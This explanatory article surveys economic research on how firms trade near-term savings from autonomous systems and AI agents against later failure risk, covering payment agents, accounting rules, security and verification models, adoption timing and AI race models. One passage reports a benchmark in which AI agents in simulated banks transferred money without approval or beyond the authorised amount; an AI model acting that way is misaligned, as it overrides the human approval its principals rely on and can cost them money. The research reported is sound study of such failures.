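# Short-term gains and long-term risk in deploying autonomous systems: how organisations weigh them

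## What firms gain now and what they risk later

Autonomous systems, such as autopilots and driverless cars, are machines and programs that work without a person approving each step. More recently, companies have begun to hand office work to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using software tools such as a web browser or a bank's payment system. Firms adopt autonomous systems mostly for commercial reasons, since a machine that needs no approval saves wages and waiting time from the first day. A serious failure, if one happens, usually comes later, and much of the damage can fall on people who had no say in the decision to adopt the system.

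Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Engineers have graded it on scales for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort AI agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run all night without asking.

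### From advice to acting alone

A hypothetical wholesaler pays 300,000 supplier invoices a year. Its clerks earn $40 an hour and spend three minutes on each invoice, so the work costs $600,000 a year.

The wholesaler might begin with an agent that reads the invoices and recommends which to pay and when, leaving a clerk to make the payments. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (2025), published by the Bank of Canada, tested such advice in a simulated payment system with sudden shortages of cash. ChatGPT's reasoning model, with no special training, recommended holding a buffer and paying urgent items first, much as a prudent cash manager would. The firm times its payments better but saves little in wages, since a clerk still handles every invoice. A bad recommendation does little harm if the clerk catches it.

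Next, the agent prepares each payment and a clerk approves it. If approval takes one minute, the wage bill falls to $200,000. How well this protects the firm depends on how it has built the approval step. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four current AI models on tasks in two simulated banks, where for some payments the agent had to request permission and check that a person had granted it. On the nine tasks he audited for this, the agents went ahead with the action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they had no approval or got the approved amount wrong. One agent saw that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, although the bank had authorised only $43,650. One of the four models never broke the rule. This is a single-author preprint and no real money moved, but an approval step that relies on the agent to wait is much weaker than payment software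 that blocks unapproved transfers.

Finally, the agent pays on its own and people read reports afterwards. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes this as a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". The wholesaler saves the remaining $200,000, pays invoices at any hour, and can take on ten times as many suppliers without hiring anyone.

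A firm can also mix these arrangements. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends automating small payments for pre-approved purposes and sending new payees or unusual amounts to a person. Or the firm can use staged release, extending a system's use or autonomy in steps that each depend on results so far. For example, it might allow payments up to $500 this quarter and up to $5,000 the next if nothing has gone wrong. Users also extend autonomy less formally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so inattention alone doesn't explain the higher share.

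### What the firm takes on

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses the term "authority exposure" for the data, other systems and decision rights that a deployed system can reach. An agent that pays invoices has more authority exposure than one that only reads them and gives advice, because it needs access to the bank account. Authority exposure differs from autonomy. An agent that runs a calculator all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but almost no authority exposure, so it can do very little harm.

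With both, the wholesaler has accepted the possibility of a rare and very large failure. Most agent errors are small. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees, in 27 of 32 attempts, usually causing a shortfall of $344.20. A colleague would notice a clerk making this error after a few times, but an agent can repeat it at machine speed. If it affected one in a hundred of the wholesaler's invoices, the total would be about $1 million a year. Better instructions help only up to a point. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the goals that designers set for an agent to a contract, which can never cover every case in advance. Davidovic and Tourpe think the main danger is letting such systems make irreversible payments without proper controls.

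Over time, firms also risk losing staff skill. Clerks who check invoices learn what a fraudulent one looks like, and after a few years without checking there may be nobody left who knows. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, uses the term "capability debt" for this situation, in which output stays steady while the firm's ability to diagnose and repair a failure declines unnoticed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, link the loss of skill to verification, or checking that a system did the right thing. In their theory, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time, and automating junior work removes the training that produces competent checkers. The mechanism seems plausible, but both papers are conceptual and neither measures how fast skill is lost.

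The wholesaler also comes to depend on a supplier. The wholesaler's agent probably runs on a model from a frontier developer (one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models), which can raise its prices or change the model. If thousands of firms rent the same model, they may also make the same mistake at the same time. Davidovic and Tourpe warn of this risk in payment systems, where agents all moving money at once could strain the cash available to settle payments.

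Autonomous systems can also harm outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank's payments agent that settles a payment with a corporate customer's agent. The limits on what each agent may do are recorded on paper and in separate systems, and neither agent can read them during the payment. The software checks credit limits and value thresholds, but not whether the customer's agent had authority to give the instruction. If it had none, one company has lost money because of the other's agent. Davidovic and Tourpe find the law unclear on who would be liable.

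### Why the accounts show the gain first

Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent act alone from 1 January. By the end of March, the company has spent $50,000 less on wages, which adds the same amount to the quarter's profit. But it has also taken on the risk that the agent will one day misdirect $10 million.

A firm's accounts do not record a liability for failures that an autonomous system might cause later. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, the international accounting standard on uncertain liabilities, a firm records a provision only when it has an obligation and will more likely than not have to pay. A failure that has not happened creates no obligation, and the standard prohibits provisions for future operating losses. Even a lawsuit already under way stays off the balance sheet if the firm will probably not have to pay, though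 the notes to the accounts must mention it unless the chance of payment is remote. This strictness is sensible because managers could otherwise book imagined losses to move profit between years.

By contrast, a firm's accounts show what it spends on resilience but not the benefit. Resilience costs are what a firm spends to make failures rarer, smaller or easier to recover from, including testing, monitoring, backups, staged release and trained staff. If the wholesaler spends $60,000 a year on monitoring its agent, its profit falls by $15,000 each quarter, but the accounts don't record the losses that monitoring prevents. They also don't list the clerks' skill as an asset, so they show no write-down when it fades.

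Managers may still take the later losses into account. A board can keep its own list of risks, and an insurer or a lender may question the firm closely about the agent. But anyone who judges the decision by the quarterly figures will see only the gains so far, not the risk of later losses.

### Three reasons to give a later loss little weight

Economists compare a possible loss with a certain saving by first calculating the expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. If the wholesaler's agent has a 1% chance each year of a failure costing $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. That is less than the $200,000 saved, so by this measure the wholesaler gains by letting the agent act alone.

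Losses would be zero in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $10 million in the other, enough to bankrupt a wholesaler worth $4 million. The average does not show this small chance of a very large loss, which is called a tail risk. Firms also mark down future gains and losses by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At 10%, a $110,000 loss one year from now counts as $100,000 today. Some of the cost may fall on people outside the firm that causes it, and that part is called an externality. If suppliers and customers would bear $7 million of the $10 million, the externality is $7 million.

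Suppose the $60,000 of monitoring would cut the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.25%. The expected loss would fall by $75,000, so the monitoring is worth slightly more than it costs. The table shows why the wholesaler may still decline to buy it. In every row, monitoring is assumed to prevent three in four failures.

| Situation | Yearly chance of failure | Loss the manager counts | Yearly benefit the manager sees | Worth $60,000? |
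|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost, correctly judged | 1% | $10 million | $75,000 | Yes |
| The loss really is small | 0.1% | $10 million | $7,500 | No |
| Others bear $7 million | 1% | $3 million | $22,500 | No |
| The manager misjudges the chance | 1%, believed to be 0.1% | $10 million | $7,500 | No, wrongly |

If the loss really is small, or so distant that discounting makes it small, a manager who declines to guard against it is making the right decision and isn't being short-sighted. If others bear the loss, the manager's calculation is correct for the firm but the result is bad for everyone taken together. Those others can include people inside the company, since a manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves the next has passed the risk to a successor.

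Misjudgements of risk are harder to correct than they seem, because managers learn little about rare events from experience. If the yearly chance of failure is 1%, the wholesaler has a 95% chance of five years without a failure, compared with 99.5% if the yearly chance is 0.1%. Five clean years therefore barely help a manager to tell a risk from one ten times smaller, though they may feel like proof of safety. Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common and so provide more information. If the bank's own limit blocks a mistaken $2 million transfer, the wholesaler can learn from it, provided that somebody treats it as a warning and not as evidence that the safeguards work.

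People misjudge the gains too. Rohde cites a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Those tools are now old and the slowdown may well have gone, so the programmers' misjudgement is the more useful finding.

A firm may decline to buy monitoring for any of three reasons, and the remedies differ. If others would bear the losses, making the firm liable for the damage helps address the problem. Liability does much less when a manager sincerely believes that the failure will not happen, because that manager needs better information. If the loss would be small, no remedy is needed. Unfortunately, the firm's visible behaviour is the same in all three cases.

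### What each kind of evidence can show

In Choi's economic model, better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it when a security breach would be very costly. This result depends on more capable systems coming with wider authority exposure, which Choi calls "a scope condition, not an empirical regularity". The model cannot be used to estimate how many firms meet that condition.

Experiments can establish causes because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. But the setting is artificial, and a volunteer who risks a few dollars of a researcher's money may not choose as a finance director whose job is at stake would.

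Accident statistics, surveys and usage records come from real firms and show patterns across many of them. They are weaker evidence about causes, since a firm that skimps on safety may differ from its rivals in many other ways, and weakest on the largest disasters, which are few. Averages can also be too reassuring. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by AI agents and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model made the classifications, and the company could not tell whether the trades that some agents ordered had gone through. The figures also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities grow fast and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting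 may leave people exposed. Firms face much the same difficulty, because they will have replaced this year's payments agent by the time good accident figures for it exist.

Only case reports, among these sources, can show how a particular decision was made. After a crash or a collapse, investigators can obtain emails and question managers to find out whether someone knew of the danger and what they said about it. But investigators study firms where something has failed. If a hundred wholesalers each accept the same 1% annual chance of failure, then in a typical year one fails and is investigated, while the other ninety-nine report good results and are not.

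## Economic models of one firm's decision

An economic model of a firm sets out the firm's choices, gains and possible losses, and works out which choice pays best. It can show when refusing to spend on safety makes sense for the person refusing, and what would have to change for that person to agree. It does not show how real managers behave.

### One safeguard, four answers

Suppose a firm can spend $4 million today on a safeguard for an autonomous system, such as a backup process that takes two years to build. From year 3 to year 10, the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $40 million failure by three percentage points. This reduces the expected loss by $1.2 million a year, or $9.6 million in total.

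To compare those savings with $4 million today, the firm has to discount them. At 5% a year, the $1.2 million saved in year 3 is worth $1.04 million now, and the $1.2 million saved in year 10 is worth $0.74 million. All eight years together come to $7.0 million, so the firm should buy, but three small changes to the calculation reverse that answer.

| Who decides | Discount rate | Savings counted | Value today | Buys for $4 million? |
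|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that bears the whole loss | 5% | $1.2 million a year, years 3 to 10 | $7.0 million | Yes |
| The same firm, discounting more steeply | 20% | $1.2 million a year, years 3 to 10 | $3.2 million | No |
| A manager who leaves after year 4 | 5% | $1.2 million a year, years 3 and 4 | $2.0 million | No |
| A firm that bears $15 million of the $40 million | 5% | $0.45 million a year, years 3 to 10 | $2.6 million | No |

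The firm would not buy at discount rates above about 15%. Companies often require new projects to clear a "hurdle rate" well above what they pay to borrow, because money and management time are scarce and people who propose projects tend to be optimistic about them. A high rate sharply reduces the value of savings that arrive late. If the same eight years of savings began in year 1, they would be worth $4.6 million even at 20%, and the firm would buy. Firms also raise the rate for risky projects, but a safeguard can warrant a lower one. A new product might fail just when the firm is struggling, whereas a safeguard is worth most in a year when it prevents a disaster. Owners with most of their wealth in the firm should therefore accept a lower return on a safeguard, as people do when they buy insurance.

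A manager who plans to leave after year 4 ignores six years of savings, and would have to stay until year 7 for the purchase to pay off. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers can act this way even when they don't plan to leave. His managers care about today's share price as well as the firm's long-run value, and investors can't tell whether a good profit came from a good business or from skipping a useful investment. Investors expect some skipping and value the shares lower because of it. A manager who buys the safeguard anyway reports a lower profit and appears to run a worse business. Managers therefore underinvest even though investors aren't misled. They would have much less reason to skip the safeguard if shareholders could observe it and judge its worth.

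A firm may bear only $15 million of a $40 million loss because it has only $15 million. Steven Shavell analysed this case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A court can order the firm to pay $40 million, but the firm will pay $15 million and go bankrupt. It therefore treats every loss above $15 million as a loss of $15 million, takes too little care, and enters risky lines of business too readily. In this example it would buy the safeguard only if it expected to bear at least $23 million, so it does not buy it. Making such a firm liable does little good unless someone makes sure it can pay, for example by requiring insurance.

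### Using less AI instead of protecting it more

The firm above has already decided how widely to use its autonomous system. In practice it could also respond to the danger by using the system less. Choi models a firm that chooses both at once, and the danger he has in mind is a security breach. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − (α/(α + d)) × λαθ − d

The firm chooses two of these quantities and takes the other three as given:

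- α is how widely the firm deploys AI, and d is what it spends on security.
- θ is how capable the AI is.
- μ is how ready the firm is to use AI, for example through redesigned workflows.
- λ is how bad a breach would be, which depends on how well the firm can contain one.

Deployment brings in (θ + μ)α. The firm pays α²/2 to reorganise its work, a cost that rises faster the more widely it deploys. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), which is 1 with no security spending and one half when spending equals deployment. Choi measures only the extra exposure that AI creates, so a value of 1 means that this exposure is undefended, not that the firm as a whole is certain to suffer a breach. A breach costs λαθ, and the final d is the security spending.

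Take security first, for a given level of deployment. One more unit of spending reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². The firm should keep spending until the last unit saves exactly one unit of loss, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). So the best security spending is

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

provided λθ is greater than 1. Below that, even the first unit of security costs more than it saves and the firm spends nothing.

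At this level of spending the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Putting both back into the profit formula leaves (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2, which is highest at

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

In this result, greater capability raises deployment through θ, because better AI is more productive, and lowers it through the square root, because better AI is more expensive to make safe. The table is for a firm with μ = 6 and λ = 4.

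| Capability θ | Deployment α* | Security spending d | Chance of a breach | Profit | Deployment if authority stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.34 | 6.11 | 35% | 5.59 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 4.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 8 | 12 |

As capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm cuts its deployment of AI by a quarter. Breaches become less likely, but each one does more damage for a given level of deployment, and the firm more than doubles its security spending. Deployment is lowest where θ equals λ, then rises again. Profit falls and rises with it, so a firm with a system of capability 1 would turn down a free upgrade to any capability below 9. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap".

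This result depends on authority exposure rising with capability. Choi's breach cost is λα multiplied by an index of authority exposure, which he sets equal to θ. In the last column of the table, the index stays at 1, as it would if the firm gave every agent only the data and permissions its task needed. Better AI then always leads to more deployment. The reversal also disappears if the firm contains breaches well enough to bring λ down to 1 or less. At θ = 4, cutting λ from 4 to 1 would raise deployment from 3 to 7. But separating databases and narrowing permissions can take years, and Choi shows in an extension that a firm may rationally leave some of this work undone because the last improvements cost so much.

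Choi says no existing dataset records whether firms give more capable AI agents more authority. He cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. That suggests careless permissions are common, but it doesn't show that better agents get more of them. His comparison of industries is only illustrative. He sets λ at 1 for the average data breach, which cost $4.88 million in IBM's 2024 figures, and scales the rest from there, so healthcare gets 2 and retail 0.71. A different starting point would move the reversal to different industries. He also leaves out AI that helps with defence, which could weaken the effect, and attackers who improve along with AI, who could strengthen it.

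Even a firm that has cut back on AI may be using too much of it once outsiders' losses are counted. Suppose that for every dollar the firm loses in a breach, outsiders lose another 50 cents. At θ = 4 the firm still chooses a deployment of 3, because it ignores outsiders' losses. Someone who counted all the losses and controlled both deployment and security would choose 1.2. A regulator who could cap deployment but had to leave security spending to the firm would choose slightly less, 1. So a firm's caution about AI is not good evidence that it has taken other people's losses into account.

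### When checking costs more than the work

In Choi's model, the firm holds back on deployment because it expects to pay for breaches. In Catalini and colleagues' theory, firms go ahead with AI whose work nobody has checked, which is also their most profitable choice.

In the theory, the two costs described earlier diverge over time. Automating a task gets exponentially cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time, including the months it can take to learn whether the work succeeded. As the gap grows, agents can do more work that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code became popular first, since a person can check those in seconds.

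Comparing the two costs gives four zones of work. The names are theirs, and the examples are only illustrations.

| Zone | Automating it | Checking it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Matching an invoice to an order |
| Runaway Risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Months of negotiation with hundreds of suppliers |
| Human Artisan | Hard | Affordable | Repairing a leaking pipe |
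| Pure Tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Choosing a future chief executive |

The problem arises in the Runaway Risk zone, where an agent's work is valuable but costs too much to check. Suppose an agent can review a supplier contract for $1, and the review is worth $50 to the firm. A lawyer would take an hour to check it and charge $200. Paying for the check would turn a gain of $49 into a loss of $151, so the firm must either trust the agent or do without it. If one review in fifty contains an error costing $5,000, the expected loss from errors is $100 per review, and the firm should not use the agent. But if customers bear $4,000 of each error, the firm's own expected loss from errors is only $20 per review. The firm then earns $29 on average from each unchecked review, while the firm and its customers together lose $51.

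Catalini and colleagues call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output meets every measure the firm tracks but fails to do what people wanted. A delay before errors surfaced would affect the firm's decision in much the same way as harm that falls on customers. If the errors took ten years to surface, a firm with a 20% discount rate would count each $5,000 as about $800.

The loss of junior training described earlier (the "Missing Junior Loop") is another delayed cost. Senior staff add to the problem when they write down what they know and the firm uses it to train the systems that replace them. For a single firm, employing a trainee resembles buying the $4 million safeguard, because the firm pays wages now and the benefit comes years later, possibly at another company.

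The authors assume the shapes of these curves and do not estimate them from data. Computing will probably keep getting cheaper, but it is much less certain that verification will stay expensive. Programmers write automatic tests that check code thousands of times for almost nothing, and a bank's software can compare every transfer with a list of approved payees. The theory requires a large amount of valuable work that cannot be checked so cheaply, and nobody has measured how much there is. The authors warn that using one AI system to check another creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. That seems right for two copies of the same model, but experiments are needed to find out how often different systems make the same mistake.

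The training claim is also open to doubt. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect practice on AI-generated cases to help people become experts sooner. If that happens fast enough, firms could lose their junior jobs and still have people who can check the AI's work.

### Waiting and piloting

A firm that is unsure about an autonomous system can wait, or try the system on a small scale and decide later. Economists call this a real option because being able to say no later is valuable, much like an investor's right to buy a share without an obligation to do so.

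In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot, and waiting. A firm's earnings in each of two periods equal its skill with AI multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. In his baseline example, the firm's skill is 0.8, the quality of today's AI is 1, and full deployment costs 2. Tewari expects AI to be 80% better by the next period, but nobody knows the exact figure in advance.

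If the firm deploys now, it pays 2 and earns 0.8 at once. By the next period, experience has raised its skill to 1. But it built its system around today's AI, and in this case the system can absorb only a fifth of the improvement in AI. The firm then earns 1.16, worth 1.10 after discounting, and ends up about 0.10 worse off. If it waits, it can see how good AI has become and deploy only if that is profitable, an option worth 0.01. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing directly, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2 before the decision. The pilot is worth 0.12 after its cost, which makes it the best choice.

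Faster progress strengthens the case for the pilot. If Tewari expects AI to improve by 140% instead of 80%, the value of the pilot rises to 0.73, while immediate deployment only just breaks even. Uncertainty also favours the pilot, because a firm that can still decide not to deploy gains from good surprises and avoids the bad ones. Immediate deployment becomes the better choice if the installed system is easy to upgrade. If the system could absorb four-fifths of the original 80% improvement, immediate deployment would be worth 0.36, well above the value of the pilot.

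In this economic model, a pilot is valuable only for what the firm still knows when the next AI model arrives, so a demonstration that teaches nobody anything is worth nothing. In the baseline case, the extra skill is worth about 0.22, which is the most a firm should pay for it.

Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than estimating them. He works at an investment firm that specialises in AI. The model has a more serious limit for a firm worried about accidents, because the only danger it includes is obsolescence. The firm gains a known amount of skill from the pilot but learns nothing about whether the system will fail. The main model also leaves out rivals, who can put a firm at a disadvantage for waiting.

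### Can anyone learn the risks without deploying?

The value of waiting to deploy a possibly dangerous system depends on whether anyone learns about the danger in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people will learn, and argue for slow adoption on that basis. In their model, each of many sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch once its gain exceeds the expected damage from being unable to switch back, so the sectors that could do the least damage should switch first.

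In a numerical example from an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average and leaves half of the affected sectors unable to switch back to the old technology. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance of danger falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption is slower when the technology improves faster because they assume that the damage grows with its abilities. The exact dates are not very reliable, because they depend on assumptions such as the 20%, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts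 to allow for lesser disasters.

Firms in this model make the same calculation but count only their own share of the damage, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

Their case for waiting assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replaces that assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion. If people can discover a harm only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and using it sooner lets them discover the harm while there is still time to withdraw.

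A manuscript of Gans (2024) sets out a two-period model. Suppose full use of an AI system brings benefits of $1 million per period, with a 35% chance that it also does $3 million of damage per period. Full use would then lose an average of $50,000 per period, so without any prospect of learning whether the system is harmful, nobody should use it. Now suppose one period of full use would show for certain whether it is, and a gain next period is worth 90% as much as the same gain today. The manuscript's formulas for the best level of use contain algebra errors, so the figures below come directly from its payoff equations.

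| How people find out | Best use in the first period | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| They never do | None | $0 |
| By using the system, which they can later withdraw | Full | $535,000 |
| By using the system, which they cannot withdraw | 46% | $88,000 |
| By a free and perfect laboratory test lasting one period | None | $585,000 |

If people can withdraw the system, they should accept an expected loss of $50,000 to find out whether it is harmful, because there is a 65% chance that it proves harmless and they can keep using it with confidence. If they can't withdraw it, full use is a mistake, because a harmful system would go on losing $2 million net. Partial use is then best, since it may reveal the harm while less is at stake.

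A perfect laboratory test beats both, but real tests miss some harmful systems. On these numbers, if people can withdraw the system, a test would have to catch 92% of harmful systems to be about as good as learning from full use. If they can't, a test that caught only 21% would match the best they could do by using the system. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman therefore depends largely on how much a test can find in advance and how easily people can reverse the decision. Their positions are also closer than their conclusions suggest, since Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption partly for simplicity and propose that later work study trying the technology in a few sectors.

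Gans makes a good case that when harm depends on how people respond to a system, some risks can be learned only by deploying it. Laboratory tests can check whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but they can't easily show whether students across a country will stop doing their own work once everyone has one. Such tests work better when the system will behave in use as it did in the test, and societies already rely on them for medicines and building materials.

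But learning from use works poorly for rare failures. In Gans's model, full use for one period always reveals the harm, but the wholesaler learned very little about a 1% yearly risk from five years without a failure. If a hundred firms each run an agent with that risk and fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails within a year, and the others can learn from it if that firm tells them. Somebody still has to suffer the failure first, which may be acceptable for a misdirected payment but not for a harm that nobody can undo. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his argument is much weaker for catastrophes.

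Both papers analyse what would be best for society, but a firm that learns by deploying keeps the knowledge, while its customers may bear much of the damage the deployment causes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must go through a restricted trial, and then use the results of any trial to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax equal to the expected harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes.

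A firm can partly control whether its choice is reversible. In the example above, the ability to withdraw the system is worth almost $450,000 to someone who bears all the gains and losses. A wholesaler that has dismissed its clerks no longer has that ability, because it would have nobody to pay the invoices if it turned the agent off.

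## Economic models of firms in competition

A firm that delays a system to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a firm may also lose customers by releasing a system that fails. Economists' models of these two risks lead to opposite conclusions about whether competition makes firms spend less or more on safety.

### A race that only one team can win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a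 safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. Armstrong and his colleagues call e "enmity", but a team can mind losing for purely commercial reasons. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, points out that firms may mind losing less if being first brings little advantage.

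Take a team that could cut its safety slightly, when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. With n equal teams it wins one race in n, and its own safety level matters only when it wins, so each unit of safety it gives up costs it 1/n. In return it wins some close races that it would otherwise have lost. Its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of safety, and each extra win is worth es, because winning is worth s on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s. Teams stop cutting when 1/n equals es/μ, which gives

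s = μ/(ne)

or full safety if that figure is above 1. If the teams don't care who wins, e is 0 and nobody cuts safety at all. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If e falls to 0.5, they all choose 0.8.

The table shows the average risk of disaster in this model when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
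| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is higher with five teams because each expects to win only one race in five, so it rarely suffers from its own lack of safety. But a third team can lower the risk if teams know their own capability and barely mind losing, since the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

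In this model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and stronger teams then have to cut theirs to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows, which is almost none if the runner-up is close behind.

Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. A safer product also doesn't earn a team any money before the race ends. Both assumptions make competition look worse for safety.

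### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms may race even when winning is worse than getting nothing, a case that the race above excludes. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they still race even though AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

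Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, published this explanation.

Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI, which would be worth $10 billion to the winner if all goes well but has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm $20 billion. The winner can expect to gain $6 billion and lose $8 billion, a net loss of $2 billion. A firm that drops out still expects to lose $8 billion, because its rival will build AGI without it. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only $5 billion. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI, but dropping out alone makes sense only if it would reduce the chance of disaster below 25%.

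Waiting loses some of its value for the same reason. In the previous section, a firm on its own could avoid a bad investment by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that delay does not protect a firm from ruin if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number, extra resources make it more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms. Firms in such a race may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm slow down without falling behind.

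### How much faster do competing labs go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race between three frontier developers, or labs. (Li Gan is not Joshua Gans, the economist whose work on learning by deployment came up earlier.) The race covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

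Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, a lab puts 50% of it into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI grows with every month that a lab runs a capable system and with each step of training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both sources of risk, and a year of it at the usual 5% cuts the risk at every later stage by almost two-thirds.

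A slower lab is exposed to danger for longer but reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. Gan calls the total danger over time "hazard". A hazard of 1% is very close to a 1% chance of catastrophe, but for larger hazards the chance is somewhat lower than the hazard figure. When labs are moving at full speed, the extra knowledge gained by slowing down outweighs the extra exposure, and one more month of delay by every lab would remove 8.3% of hazard.

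A lab that finishes a month sooner gains 0.25% because its profits arrive earlier and 2.5% because it is more likely to win the commercial prize for leadership, for a total private gain of 2.75%. A catastrophe would destroy the future profits of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

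The industry as a whole gains much less from speed. One of the labs will win the prize whatever the speed, so the labs' combined gain from finishing a month sooner is only the 0.25% from earlier profits. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff would add months of delay until another month removed only 0.25% of hazard.

The table separates the two reasons for racing.

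| What each lab responds to | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and a third of the losses (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the losses its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the losses | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
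| No prize for speed, and all the losses (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

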